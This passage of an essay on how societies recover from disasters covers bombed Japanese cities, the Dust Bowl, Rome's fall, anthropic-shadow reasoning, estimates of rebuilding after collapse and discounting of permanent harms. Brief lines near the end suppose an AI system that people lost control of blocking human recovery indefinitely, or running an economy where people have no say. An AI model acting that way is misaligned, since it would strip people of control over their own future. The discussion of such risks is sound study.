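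The wartime damage a Japanese city suffered depended heavily on chance. Sapporo was largely out of range, American planners spared Niigata as a possible atomic target, and Nagasaki's bomb would have fallen on Kokura if clouds had not hidden it. Davis and Weinstein compared how much 303 cities grew or shrank between 1940 and 1947 with how fast they grew afterward, using only the part of the wartime change that deaths and destroyed buildings could account for. The cities that had shrunk most grew fastest. In the basic comparison, the typical city had regained its old share of Japan's population by 1960. When the comparison was adjusted for each city's prewar growth, cities had made up about three-quarters of the loss by 1960 and returned to their old trend by 1965, within 20 years.

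*A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (Davis and Weinstein, 2004) looked at eight kinds of manufacturing in 114 cities and found that a bombed city typically recovered even the specific industries it had before the war.

These results describe each city's size relative to the others, so they do not show when Japan as a whole recovered. They also do not show whether the same people came back, though in most cities many did. In the average city with casualties, only about 1 percent of residents died, and much of the regrowth came from people who had lost their homes and returned after a few years away. In Hiroshima, by contrast, the city government estimates that 140,000 of about 350,000 people had died by the end of 1945.

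*The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* (Takeda and Yamagishi, 2024) tracks Hiroshima's recovery block by block. The bomb destroyed almost every building within two kilometers of the center, and survivors crowded into the outskirts, leaving the center, once the densest part of the city, the least populated. By 1950 the center was densely populated again. The city as a whole had more people in 1955 than in 1935 and returned to its old trend about 20 years after the bombing.

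The center's five-year recovery was slightly less complete than it sounds. In the simplest estimate, blocks had regained 71 percent of their lost density by 1950, measured in logarithms. On that scale, a block that had lost 90 percent of its density would have returned to only about half its old level, relative to a block that had lost nothing. The estimate rises to as much as 90 percent when Takeda and Yamagishi control for local features such as altitude and distance to water. The center had also been declining relative to the suburbs before the war, so a full return to the 1936 pattern would have put it above its prewar trend.

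Takeda and Yamagishi found little in the geography of Hiroshima's center to explain why people went back, since most of the city is flat and close to water. In their model, people returned because they expected others to return, and having many people there made the center a good place to live and work. The model also allows an outcome in which nobody expects the center to recover, and it doesn't. They suggest that the city's published rebuilding plan, the tram network and the survival of private land titles helped people expect a recovery.

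This seems to conflict with the 2004 study, which found no sign that a large enough shock could push a city into a different stable state. Both could be right if almost everyone expects an old city to revive after a war, because that expectation would prevent the bad outcome. But nobody has observed the bad outcome in Hiroshima. It comes from a simulation based on where people chose to live between 1955 and 1975, so it is best treated as a possibility.

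In Tokyo, the damage lasted longer in some neighborhoods than in the city as a whole. The air raids of 1945 killed about 100,000 people there and destroyed the homes of about 2.5 million. Wind spread the fires unevenly, so a razed district could lie next to an intact one. Harada, Ito and Smith (2019), in *Destruction from Above*, found that decades later the most heavily bombed neighborhoods had more crime, higher unemployment and less-educated residents. In Smith's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, an essay on the later version of the research, the differences are modest and some vary from year to year. It is still surprising that they survived Tokyo's enormous postwar growth. A comparison of whole cities would miss these differences, because a city can regain its old size while some of its neighborhoods stay behind.

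### Farmland in the Dust Bowl

In the 1930s, drought killed the crops on the American Plains, where farmers had plowed up the native grass, and storms blew away the exposed topsoil. *The Enduring Impact of the American Dust Bowl* (Hornbeck 2012) compares counties that lost more than three-quarters of their topsoil with counties in the same state that lost less than a quarter and had been similar before 1930. Between 1930 and 1940, the value of an acre of farmland fell by 30 percent in the badly eroded counties and 17 percent in counties with medium erosion, relative to the least eroded counties.

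Land prices also show what buyers expected, because the price of a farm reflects the income it should earn in all future years. If buyers had thought the eroded farms would recover, prices would have fallen by less than current farm revenue. They fell by about as much or slightly more, so buyers apparently expected almost no recovery. They were right on average, since land in the badly eroded counties was still worth much less between 1978 and 1992, by about the same margin as in 1940. Hornbeck estimates that farmers' later adjustments made up for less than a quarter of the original loss.

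Government experts advised farmers to switch from wheat to hay and from crops to pasture, which suffer less on thin soil, but most of the change came 15 to 30 years late. Lack of credit was probably one reason, since some of Hornbeck's estimates suggest that farmers switched faster where they had better access to capital.

Instead, people moved away or did not move in. By 1940 the population of the badly eroded counties was about 12 percent lower relative to the less eroded ones, and by 1960 it was more than a fifth lower. New industry did not arrive to replace farming. By 1950 unemployment was no higher there than elsewhere, mainly because fewer people were looking for work.

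The land and the people therefore recovered very differently. Hornbeck's *Dust Bowl Migrants* uses the 1940 census, which recorded where people had lived in 1935. About 7 percent of all Plains residents had moved more than 200 miles in those five years, and the rate was 2.6 percentage points higher for people from badly eroded counties. In 1939, people from those counties earned only slightly less in wages on average than people from less eroded ones, and the gap was similar for those who moved and those who stayed.

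Wages leave out what farmers earned from their own land, so this result provides little evidence about owners, who bore the fall in land values. It may also miss harm to children. *The dust was long in settling* (2014) found more poverty and disability, and fewer college degrees, among adults whom the Dust Bowl had affected as children, especially before birth. But a study mentioned in Hornbeck's 2012 paper did not detect later health effects in people born in regions with failed harvests, so the question is open.

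### What the recoveries depended on

Six differences between the cases seem to matter most. About a dozen cases are too few to measure how much each difference contributed, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

How long recovery takes probably depends more on what was lost than on how much. The best evidence comes from German science departments, some of which lost staff when the Nazi government dismissed scientists, most of them Jewish, while others lost buildings to Allied bombs. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, estimated that losing 10 percent of a department's scientific talent cut its output about four times as much in the short run as losing 10 percent of its facilities. In an earlier draft, Waldinger (2012) found that bombed departments had recovered by 1961, while those that lost scientists had not by 1980. A department that still has people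 who know how to use a laboratory can rebuild it. Lost topsoil was even harder to replace. Trust may be slow to rebuild too, since the most heavily bombed neighborhoods in Tokyo were less likely to have a registered neighborhood association decades later.

Recovery also depends on whether the cause of the damage has stopped. The bombing of Japan ended in August 1945. Radiation at the center of the Hiroshima blast fell to a thousandth of its initial level within a day and a millionth within a week, and a typhoon that September probably washed away much of what remained. Rumors that nothing would grow there for 75 years were wrong. The caesium around Fukushima will last for decades. In Cambodia, American bombs were less likely to explode when they landed in fertile soil, and many are still there. Lin (2020) argues in *How War Changes Land* that farmers respond to this danger by avoiding investments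 that pay off only years later, which keeps them poor. Smith notes that this reversed the fortunes of different areas, since the most fertile land became the most dangerous to farm. Research on Vietnam has found no lasting effect of the bombing on local poverty or literacy, so the destruction itself seems to have mattered much less there.

Undamaged places can supply what a damaged place has lost. Hiroshima's outskirts sheltered survivors within walking distance of the center, and the rest of Japan could send newcomers. A Japanese research project's *2023 Fiscal Year Final Research Report* describes how Hiroshima's sewing needle makers invested in advanced foreign technology and competed with British products in Asian markets. The Plains got help partly from seed companies. Moscona (2025), in *Environmental Catastrophe and the Direction of Invention*, found that breeders developed more new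 varieties of the crops that the Dust Bowl had damaged most. Because breeders respond to the whole market for a crop, he measured how badly each county's crops had suffered in other Plains counties. Where that damage was greatest, erosion caused almost no long-run fall in land value. Some places therefore did recover, though Hornbeck's average doesn't show it. Outside help is weaker when many places are in trouble at once, as many American factory towns were after 2001.

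The record of banking crises suggests that governments can shorten a recovery when they have room to act. But Japanese cities recovered with very little public money. In 1947 Hiroshima had 0.56 billion yen for rebuilding and needed an estimated 23 billion. Davis and Weinstein calculate that reconstruction spending accounted for less than one percentage point of growth in the most heavily damaged cities, which grew by 55 to 96 percent between 1947 and 1960. Public money probably matters more in a slump, when people and factories stand idle for lack of customers, than in a ruined city where people already want to rebuild. Bad policy can also slow recovery. Bombed cities in West Germany regained their populations much as Japan's did, but those in East Germany did not, possibly because central planning held back housing. On the Plains, New Deal spending on public works reduced the harm to men's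 incomes. Payments to farmers who took land out of production seem to have made that harm worse, because farms then needed fewer workers.

People who can move or change occupations often recover even when their town or trade does not. The people pushed out by the Dust Bowl had less schooling than those who stayed, so leaving was not limited to the educated. Few workers hurt by Chinese imports moved away, and older telephone operators found it harder to change occupations than the young women who would otherwise have become operators. Retraining also helps, though its effect on pay can fade. When people leave, the town loses customers, taxpayers and often its young people, so a government that pays people to leave may help them while making the town less likely to recover.

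Contested blame has the weakest evidence of the six factors. The Cordova residents who sued over the Exxon Valdez spill had probably also lost the most, so it is hard to separate the effects of the lawsuits from the effects of the losses. Compensation may matter more than blame. Smith suspects the gaps between Tokyo's neighborhoods lasted partly because the government never compensated air raid victims. This is plausible, but nobody has compared these neighborhoods with similar ones whose residents were compensated.

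| Case | Main loss | Did the cause stop? | What recovered | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese cities bombed in 1945 | Buildings, and in Hiroshima many of the residents | Yes, in August 1945 | Relative size and industries, within 20 years | In Tokyo, some neighborhoods still worse off decades later |
| US Dust Bowl | Topsoil | The drought ended, but the soil was gone | Wages of most residents, and employment by 1950 | Land values in badly eroded counties, still lower in 1992 |
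| Cambodian farmland | Safe use of fertile soil | No, unexploded bombs remain | Less in the most fertile bombed areas | Safe farming on some of the best land |
| Banking crises | Credit, investment and some skills | Usually | Income per person at its old peak, after 8.3 years on average | Output, usually still below its old trend ten years later |
| US towns exposed to Chinese imports | Factory jobs | Imports stopped surging around 2010 | Total number of jobs, by 2013 | Factory jobs and many former workers' pay |
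| Telephone operators | One occupation | No, dialing was permanent | Jobs for the next young women, almost at once | Older operators' jobs and pay |
| Fukushima | Safe land and whole communities | Slowly, as radiation falls | Safety in most of the prefecture, within 15 years | About 80 percent of the evacuated towns' population |
| Exxon Valdez | Wildlife and fishing income | The spill ended, but some oil remains | 15 of 28 injured resources, by 2014 | Herring, and one group of killer whales |
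| Bhopal | Lives and health | The gas leak ended, but pollution continues | The city's population | The health of many survivors |

No single condition explains every case in the table. The immediate cause of the damage stopped in both Hiroshima and the Plains. Hiroshima regained its population because people could replace its buildings, while the loss of topsoil kept most eroded counties on the Plains poorer. The killer whales have even less chance of recovering, because no other group can replace them. In the other cases, many people recovered by finding another way to earn a living, though they did not get back what they had lost.

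### When shocks come close together

Most of these cases involve a single large shock. If another arrives before the recovery is complete, the losses add up. Suppose each shock costs 10 percent of normal output, and the loss has a half-life of five years. If shocks come 20 years apart, the loss shrinks to less than 1 percent of normal output before the next one hits, but if they come two years apart, about three-quarters of it remains.

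After many shocks, the gap settles into a repeating cycle in which it shrinks by exactly 10 points between shocks. It peaks just after each shock at 10 ÷ (1 − 0.5^(*T*/5)) percent, where *T* is the number of years between shocks.

| Years between shocks | Gap just after a shock | Gap just before the next | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.7% | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 13.3% | 3.3% | 7.2% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 14.4% |
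| 2 | 41.3% | 31.3% | 36.1% |

With shocks two years apart, an economy that would have coped well with any one of them is about 39 percent poorer at the tenth shock, 18 years after the first, than it would have been without them. The average size of this gap depends only on the size of the shocks and the ratio of the half-life to the time between shocks. If shocks come ten times as often, the economy has to recover ten times as fast to keep the average gap the same, which here means a half-life of six months.

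This is an illustration, and nobody has measured such a sequence. If each shock instead reduced actual output by 10 percent, the losses would be smaller and the gap would peak at about 31 percent. If part of each loss never faded, as Cerra and Saxena's work on recessions suggests, the economy would fall further behind with every shock. The example also assumes that an economy recovers from the tenth shock no faster than from the first.

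Archaeological evidence casts doubt on that last assumption. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, studied 16 regions over 30,000 years. They estimated population roughly from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period, and counted a downturn whenever that number fell clearly below the level expected from the region's growth. They found 154 downturns, with a median length of 98 years. Where downturns were more frequent, populations fell less and regained more of what they had lost.

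The measure of frequency makes this finding less certain than it looks. Riris and colleagues divided each downturn's number in its region's sequence by how long it lasted. A region's third downturn therefore scores 60 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, but only 6 if it lasted 500. A short downturn counts as frequent even if it followed centuries of calm. If short downturns also tend to be shallow, the data would show some link between frequency and recovery even if nobody had learned from earlier downturns. Later downturns also score higher, so frequency partly reflects other changes over time, such as the spread of farming. It is still reasonable to think that people learned from experience. Riris and colleagues suggest that downturns may have spread useful knowledge between communities and encouraged them to invest in infrastructure, but they call this speculation.

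Even if the finding is right, more frequent shocks can still widen the average gap. Suppose shocks that used to come every 20 years start coming every ten, and practice cuts the half-life from five years to three. The average gap still rises from 3.6 to 4.3 percent. The half-life would have to fall to two and a half years to keep the average gap unchanged. Something similar may have happened in prehistory. In 86 percent of the downturns, the population ended below its starting level, often because another downturn interrupted the recovery.

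The prehistoric populations also had far more time to learn between downturns. The South African region that scored highest for frequency had 17 downturns in 9,950 years, or about one every six centuries. Farmers who face a drought every few generations can pass on better ways to store food, but workers who lose their trade twice in ten years may not have time to master a new one. Shocks this close together could also leave them with smaller savings and less confidence for the next.

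*How long until recovery after collapse?*, Existential Crunch's review of research on societal collapse, draws a more worrying conclusion from Riris and colleagues, that modern civilization might recover slowly from a collapse because it has so little practice. The review also says that most of the prehistoric declines took 100 to 500 years to recover from, but only 31 percent of the downturns lasted that long, and about as many were over within 50 years. Modern societies have had plenty of practice with recessions and wars, but they can usually borrow money, import food and hire experts from places that escaped the damage, and they have never had to recover when no such places were left.

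## Can a record of recoveries tell us about harms nobody recovers from?

Most of the societies described so far recovered at least partly. We can conclude from this that future societies will recover too only if the known cases fairly represent what can happen to a society, a much larger shock would leave in place whatever made the earlier recoveries possible, and nobody would be working to prevent the recovery. All three assumptions become doubtful when the harm is very large.

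### The cases nobody recorded

Economists can study a recovery only where somebody kept records before and after the shock. Reinhart and Rogoff's list of banking crises covers countries with decades of income figures, which a state that broke up or a people that died out would seldom have. Rodriguez, in a post on whether a global collapse would lead to extinction, notes that many societies have collapsed without recovering, although humanity as a whole has survived so far.

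Human extinction is the extreme case of this problem. Biologists can document the decline of the AT1 killer whales as outside observers, but nobody would be left to document human extinction, so it cannot appear in any history that people read.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people underestimate the deadliest risks because they can only look back on disasters that left survivors. Imagine 1,000 planets, each with a 50 percent chance of a giant volcanic eruption in a given million years, where only one eruption in ten leaves any survivors. About 500 planets have no eruption, and 50 have one and survive it. Of the 550 planets that still have inhabitants, only 9 percent have an eruption in their past. Inhabitants who took 9 percent as the true rate would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If every eruption killed everyone, no inhabited planet would have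 one in its past, and the paper concludes that we should have no confidence in estimates of such risks based on history.

The philosopher Thomas (2024) rejects this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. The inhabitants also know that their planet has survived, which would be unlikely if deadly eruptions were common. Suppose their records cover 11 million-year periods and contain one eruption, and they want to know whether the true eruption rate is 50 percent or 9 percent per period.

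| | If the true rate is 50% | If the true rate is 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 10% |
| Chance of surviving with exactly one eruption | 0.05% | 3.9% |

The middle row shows the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, a single eruption is about four times as likely if the true rate is high. But survival is about 280 times as likely if the rate is low. Together, the evidence favors the low rate by about 72 to 1, the same as if eruptions never killed anybody. The inhabitants can therefore trust the frequency they observe, as long as their record is long enough.

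Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched Earth. Her existence never depended on Earth's volcanoes, so she has no reason to correct for an anthropic shadow. A human historian has the same evidence about eruptions, so the two should reach the same estimate.

This reply looks right, although Thomas acknowledges that it depends on a disputed view of how to reason about one's own place in the world. The shadow returns if one assumes many inhabited planets and compares humanity only with observers at the same stage of their planet's history, but it is hard to say why that should be the comparison group. The dispute also matters less in practice than it might seem. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) avoided the shadow by using the date when Earth formed. Its method implies that catastrophes that destroy whole planets strike a given region of space at most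 once every 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas's simpler method gives 4.5 billion years.

Ordinary selection is a bigger problem for the record of recoveries. In another of Thomas's examples, a man seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. He has learned nothing about the diet, because he chose people who had already survived. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all had reached 100, their survival would have been excellent evidence for the diet. Countries with long, unbroken statistics are more like the centenarians than the people picked at random.

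Survival can still put a limit on some risks. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimate this limit for natural extinction from the fact that our species is at least 200,000 years old. If the chance of extinction from natural causes were 1 in 14,000 each year, humans would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long (e^(−200,000/14,000)). At 1 in 87,000, they would have had about a 10 percent chance. The true annual rate is therefore almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. The longer history of the genus *Homo* suggests a rate below 1 in 870,000.

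### Recovery without an undamaged outside

Most of the societies described so far recovered with help from places that had escaped the damage. A global catastrophe could remove most of that help at once.

A catastrophe would probably not hit every place equally. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone across the wide range of environments where people live, and leave the rest unable to support themselves or have children. Rodriguez expects that even a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight, might end farming in the Northern Hemisphere but not in all of the Southern Hemisphere. She estimates that one to two billion people are subsistence farmers, and many of them could feed themselves without global trade.

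Rodriguez uses a simple calculation to show why it helps for survivors to be spread out. If 8 million survivors lived in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it is 45 percent. As she says, this assumes that each group's fate is independent of the others. If there were a 10 percent chance of something that killed every group, such as a lasting collapse of the climate or an engineered disease, the chance of extinction would be at least 10 percent however many groups there were.

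Survivors of a worldwide collapse would have to rely on what the old world left behind instead of outside help. Rodriguez counts about 2.6 million libraries. About 80,000 of them are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where books last longer. Scrap metal, engines and generators would give survivors materials and models to copy.

But a library cannot provide food or nurses, and some skills are hard to learn from books. Small populations also tend to lose skills, because each generation has fewer people who might surpass their teachers. Rodriguez describes a group of islanders in Vanuatu who forgot how to build seaworthy canoes and were stranded for generations. If the German science departments are a guide, a catastrophe that killed most experts would be harder to recover from than one that destroyed only their workplaces.

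### When somebody prevents the recovery

A drought or a bank run does not get worse because people are recovering from it. The American bombing of Japan ended when Japan surrendered, and the United States later wanted a prosperous ally. The drone strike on the Chernobyl arch is the closest thing to deliberate interference with recovery in the cases described so far.

In many historical cases, the people who caused a harm stayed afterward. Settlers in the Americas took land from Indigenous peoples and then depended on keeping it, and most of those peoples have never got it back. Economists who study recovery rarely include such cases, partly because the state that caused the harm usually also keeps the statistics.

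A measured recovery time may not predict recovery when someone is working to prevent it. A society whose losses have a half-life of five years repairs about 13 percent of the remaining gap each year. If a ruler undoes that much every year, the gap never closes, even though the society would recover quickly if left alone.

So far, every dictatorship old enough to judge has eventually fallen or changed. Many ended because the ruler died, soldiers and officials changed sides, or another country defeated the regime. A regime that controlled the whole world would have no foreign enemy, and one that could automate surveillance and policing would need fewer loyal people. An AI system that people had lost control of would have the same advantages, and it would not die of old age.

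Rodriguez thinks it unlikely that anyone could force all survivors of a collapse to give up technology, because coercion on a global scale would require advanced weapons and surveillance. This is reassuring about a world reduced to hunting and gathering, but not about one that keeps its technology, because a ruler there would already have those tools.

### Western Europe after Rome

The best-known example of a large and long-lasting loss is the end of the Western Roman Empire in the fifth century. Nobody has income figures for the period, so the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins, in a 2005 book, used the remains of everyday goods such as pots, roof tiles and coins instead. Under the empire, even modest households had well-made pottery. In Britain, most such goods vanished within decades of the end of Roman rule around 410, and potters stopped using the wheel for about three centuries. Ward-Perkins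 argues that Britain's economy became simpler than it had been before the Romans came.

Some techniques took much longer to return. Rodriguez notes that builders largely lost the ability to make concrete structures and did not regain it until 1824, roughly 1,400 years later, although the Pantheon in Rome was still standing as a model. Her example is a little simplified, since a few engineers were using similar materials in the 18th century, but the delay was still well over a thousand years.

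It is less clear how much ordinary people lost. Nikola Koepke and Joerg Baten, who collected measurements of skeletons from across Europe, found that people were slightly taller in the fifth and sixth centuries than under the empire. Taller adults usually ate better as children. Perhaps these people did because fewer of them were sharing the land. A peasant in 550 may have eaten better than one in 150 while living in a worse house with worse pots. The date of recovery therefore depends on whether one counts manufactured goods, towns or nutrition.

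The collapse of the Roman West also left other regions undamaged. The eastern half of the empire remained prosperous for at least another century, and scholars there and later in the Islamic world preserved much of the ancient learning. Even so, parts of the West took centuries to regain what they had lost. But most people there had no printed books and no idea of steady technical progress, so their experience is a poor guide to how fast a modern society would rebuild.

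### Rodriguez's estimates of rebuilding

Rodriguez's best guess is that survivors would take 100 to 3,700 years to rebuild industry, with a 97 to 99.99 percent chance that they would eventually succeed. These odds apply only if some people survive the first generation.

She starts from how long farming and industry took to arise the first time. Farming arose independently in several regions within about 5,000 years, after the climate stabilized at the end of the last ice age. She therefore expects survivors to return to it within years if the climate allows, and most of the wait to be for industry. About 10,000 years passed between the first farms and the British Industrial Revolution, and she treats this as the average wait if history ran again. Since industrialization happened only once, nobody knows whether Britain was early or late. The Roman Empire and Song China, which had blast furnaces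 and water-powered textile machines by the 11th century, may have come close, or may have lacked something essential. In her pessimistic case, industry had only a 10 percent chance of arriving as soon as it did, and the average wait is 90,000 years.

She then estimates how much faster survivors would be than the first farmers.

| What would differ the second time | Effect on the speed of rebuilding |
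|---|---|
| Leftover goods, but scarcer natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge, mainly from books | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All five multiplied | About 3 to 90 times |

Dividing 10,000 years by 90 and by 3 gives roughly her best guess, and dividing 90,000 years by the same numbers gives roughly the pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000 years.

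Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, such as property rights and the scientific method, and Rodriguez calls that factor very speculative. Without it, survivors would be between half as fast and nine times as fast as the first farmers, and the best guess would be about 1,100 to 18,000 years. Her ranges are also for the average wait, and the actual wait could be far longer. If the average were 3,700 years, there would be a one in twenty chance of waiting more than 11,000 years.

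The chance that survivors rebuild before going extinct is *E* ÷ (*E* + *R*), where *E* is the average number of years extinction would take and *R* is the average number rebuilding would take. Rodriguez sets *E* at 870,000 years, based on the survival of the genus *Homo*. With *R* at 30,000 years, the chance is 97 percent. If *E* were only 14,000 years, the chance would range from 99 percent in her best case to 32 percent in her worst.

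The high odds therefore depend largely on assuming that survivors would face only the natural risks that humanity faced in the past. That is optimistic, because a few thousand people in one valley are easier to wipe out than a species spread over several continents, and damage from the catastrophe might continue. Rodriguez has become more worried since she wrote the draft, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years. She also doubts that enough easily accessible resources would remain after several collapses. She is more confident about a first rebuilding, since one American surface mine produced twice as much coal in 2018 as all of Britain did in 1850.

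80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience*, a page by a career-advice organization, cites Rodriguez's work for somewhat lower odds of 90 to 97 percent after a nuclear winter that killed 90 to 99.99 percent of people. It adds that very little research exists and that the conclusion could be wrong. Some readers of Rodriguez's draft thought she was too pessimistic. One argued that people who knew what airplanes and cannons could do would rebuild within about 200 years. Other readers pointed to depleted fuel and phosphorus. Nobody has evidence that would settle the matter, so the estimates are most useful for showing which assumptions the answer depends on.

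### Would a rebuilt society have as good a future?

Rebuilding industry would also restore the ability to build nuclear weapons and engineer diseases. Humanity would be back at roughly the point where the catastrophe happened, with fewer easily accessible resources and perhaps different values. Rodriguez suggests that modern values might not outlast the people who remember the old world. The abolition of slavery, for instance, is recent compared with her recovery times.

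Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of a good long-term future today, and a society that rebuilt after a collapse would have a 70 percent chance. If the chance of rebuilding is 97 percent, a collapse lowers the overall chance from 80 to 68 percent. Only about 2 of those 12 points come from the possibility that nobody rebuilds. The other 10 come from the rebuilt society's lower chance of a good future, which Rodriguez's odds do not measure.

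The gap between 80 and 70 is hypothetical, and it could be reversed if survivors learned to handle dangerous technology more carefully. One commenter on her draft guessed that global catastrophes would reduce humanity's long-term potential by something like 10 percent, partly because worse values might become permanent with the help of AI. This is only an informed hunch, but it is far larger than the 0.01 to 3 percent loss one would infer from the odds of rebuilding alone.

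### What past survival can rule out

Data on past recoveries can put an upper bound on the estimated risk of permanent loss from familiar shocks. If all 100 countries in a sample regained their old peak after a banking crisis, a failure rate above 2.3 percent would be unlikely, because at that rate there would be only a 10 percent chance of all 100 recovering. This bound applies only to countries like those in the sample.

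By the same standard, a short history rules out very little. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. If they had carried a constant 2.8 percent chance of ending humanity each year, we would still have had a 10 percent chance of surviving this long. For a technology that has existed for four years, a 44 percent annual risk would leave the same chance of survival. These are the highest risks that our survival so far doesn't rule out, not estimates of the danger. Ćirković and colleagues also observe that it is generally difficult to learn about man-made hazards from deep history.

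For a hazard nobody would recover from, studying its causes gives better evidence than past recoveries do. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids or stray black holes by observing the sky, without waiting for one to hit Earth. Nobody has an equally good theory of how an advanced AI system will behave, so the evidence has to come from testing what such systems can do and how people might lose control of them.

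Past recovery times are more useful for judging how long a global recovery would take than whether one is possible. They are best treated as rough minimums, because even Hiroshima and the evacuated towns around Fukushima were in a country that still had food, trains and a government.

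## How much worse is a permanent harm than one that lasts for decades?

Past recoveries suggest how long a society may take to repair a loss, but a government also needs to know how much that time matters. The usual method is to add up the losses from a harm in every future year, using a discount rate to give later years less weight. A government can then work out how large a harm that fades over decades would have to be to be as bad as a given risk of losing everything.

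### Adding up the losses

Suppose a shock cuts yearly output by a fraction *L*, the loss fades at a rate *r* a year, and the discount rate is *d*. After *t* years the remaining loss is *L*e^(−*rt*), or *L*e^(−(*r*+*d*)*t*) after discounting. Adding up all future years gives a total discounted loss of *L* ÷ (*d* + *r*), measured in years of output. If the loss never fades, *r* is zero and the total is *L* ÷ *d*. If all output is lost forever, *L* is also 1 and the total is 1 ÷ *d*.

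At a discount rate of 2 percent, a 10 percent loss of output with a half-life of ten years amounts to about 1.1 years of output. The loss fades at 6.9 percent a year (ln(2) ÷ 10), and 0.1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.069) is about 1.1. A permanent 10 percent loss amounts to 5 years of output, and a permanent loss of all output amounts to 50.

We can compare risks by multiplying each loss by its probability. A 10 percent chance of the fading loss means losing 0.11 years of output on average, which is as bad as a 0.22 percent chance of total loss. A 10 percent chance of the permanent loss is as bad as a 1 percent chance of total loss.

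| Harm | Cost at *d* = 2% (years of output) | Cost at *d* = 0.1% (years of output) | Chance of total loss as bad as a 10% chance of this harm, *d* = 2% | The same, *d* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% loss, half-life of 10 years | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.22% | 0.014% |
| 10% loss, half-life of 30 years | 2.3 | 4.1 | 0.46% | 0.041% |
| 10% loss that ends after 100 years | 4.3 | 9.5 | 0.86% | 0.095% |
| Permanent 10% loss | 5 | 100 | 1% | 1% |
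| Total loss | 50 | 1,000 | 10% | 10% |

If output never returns to its old trend after a banking crisis, as Cerra and Saxena's work suggests, a crisis that cuts output by 10 percent is about four and a half times as bad as it would be if the loss halved every ten years. Someone who thinks a permanent loss and a recovery at that rate are equally likely should value preventing the crisis at about three years of output, nearly three times as much as if the recovery were certain.

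A lower discount rate raises the cost of permanent harms much more than the cost of harms that fade. Cutting the rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent makes total loss 20 times as costly, but the fading loss only 27 percent more costly. A permanent 10 percent loss also becomes 20 times as costly, so it is a tenth as bad as total loss at any discount rate. But at 0.1 percent, about nine-tenths of its cost comes after the first hundred years, and few economic records cover much more than a century. At 2 percent, a loss that lasts a century is nearly as bad as a permanent one, so the dispute over whether recessions cause permanent losses or very slow-fading ones matters little.

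### What the sums leave out

The formula counts only output. At the usual $10 million a life, killing everyone would cost about 118 years of output, more than twice the 50 years in the table, even without counting future generations. Recoverable harms also kill people. COVID-19 had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent and cost the United States nearly 4 percent of GDP. Valued the same way, the deaths were about nine times as costly as the lost output, though this uses an average value of life and many of the victims were old.

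An average loss also doesn't show who bears it. Suppose well-being rises by the same amount each time someone's income doubles. If a fifth of the population loses half its income, total well-being falls about a third more than if everyone loses 10 percent, although total income falls by the same amount in both cases. The formula therefore understates harms that fall on a few towns or occupations.

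The table also assumes that output would otherwise stay constant. If output grows at a rate *g*, a permanent 10 percent loss grows with it, and *d* in the formula becomes *d* − *g*. A 4 percent discount rate with 2 percent growth gives the same results as a 2 percent rate with no growth, but a 3 percent rate with 2 percent growth doubles the cost of permanently losing all output, from 50 to 100 years of output. Economists often partly offset this by giving an extra dollar less weight when people are richer.

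Output is an especially poor measure of the harm from a lasting loss of human control. An economy run by AI could keep growing while people had no say in what it produced, and the formula would then show a gain.

### The case for overriding priority

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he believed most people would disagree. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old. If all of that possible history were a day, less than a second would have passed.

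Parfit pointed out that people who care mainly about science, art and justice should also accept his argument, since the greatest achievements in all three probably lie in the future. The argument doesn't require the view that a larger sum of happiness is always better.

The formula can give either Parfit's answer or the more common one, depending on the discount rate. Suppose the first war cuts total output by 99 percent, and half of the remaining gap closes every 300 years. At a 2 percent discount rate, the losses are 44 years of output from the first war and 50 from extinction, so most of the damage comes from the first 99 percent, as most people think. At 0.1 percent, the losses are 299 and 1,000 years, so going from the first war to extinction adds more than twice the loss from the first war itself. People who disagree with Parfit may care less about the distant future.

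Bostrom calculated in a 2013 paper that if a billion people live on Earth at a time for another billion years, there will be 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. Ord estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, and a 10 percent chance from AI alone. If both are right, reducing these risks should come before almost anything else a government could do.

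### Discounting and the chance of surviving

The most direct objection is that governments discount the future. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American regulators have used discount rates from 2 to 7 percent. At 7 percent, a permanent loss of all output counts as a loss of only about 14 years of output.

Regulators justify these rates partly by people's impatience and partly by the return that money could earn elsewhere. The second reason makes sense for money, but nobody can invest a life and collect more lives later. At 2 percent a year, one death today would count for as much as 20,000 deaths in 500 years, which is hard to defend. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen considers whether it is acceptable to care less about later generations because they are less closely related to us, much as parents favor their own children, and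 he defends this idea against Parfit's objections. It might justify some discounting, but it does not by itself determine how much.

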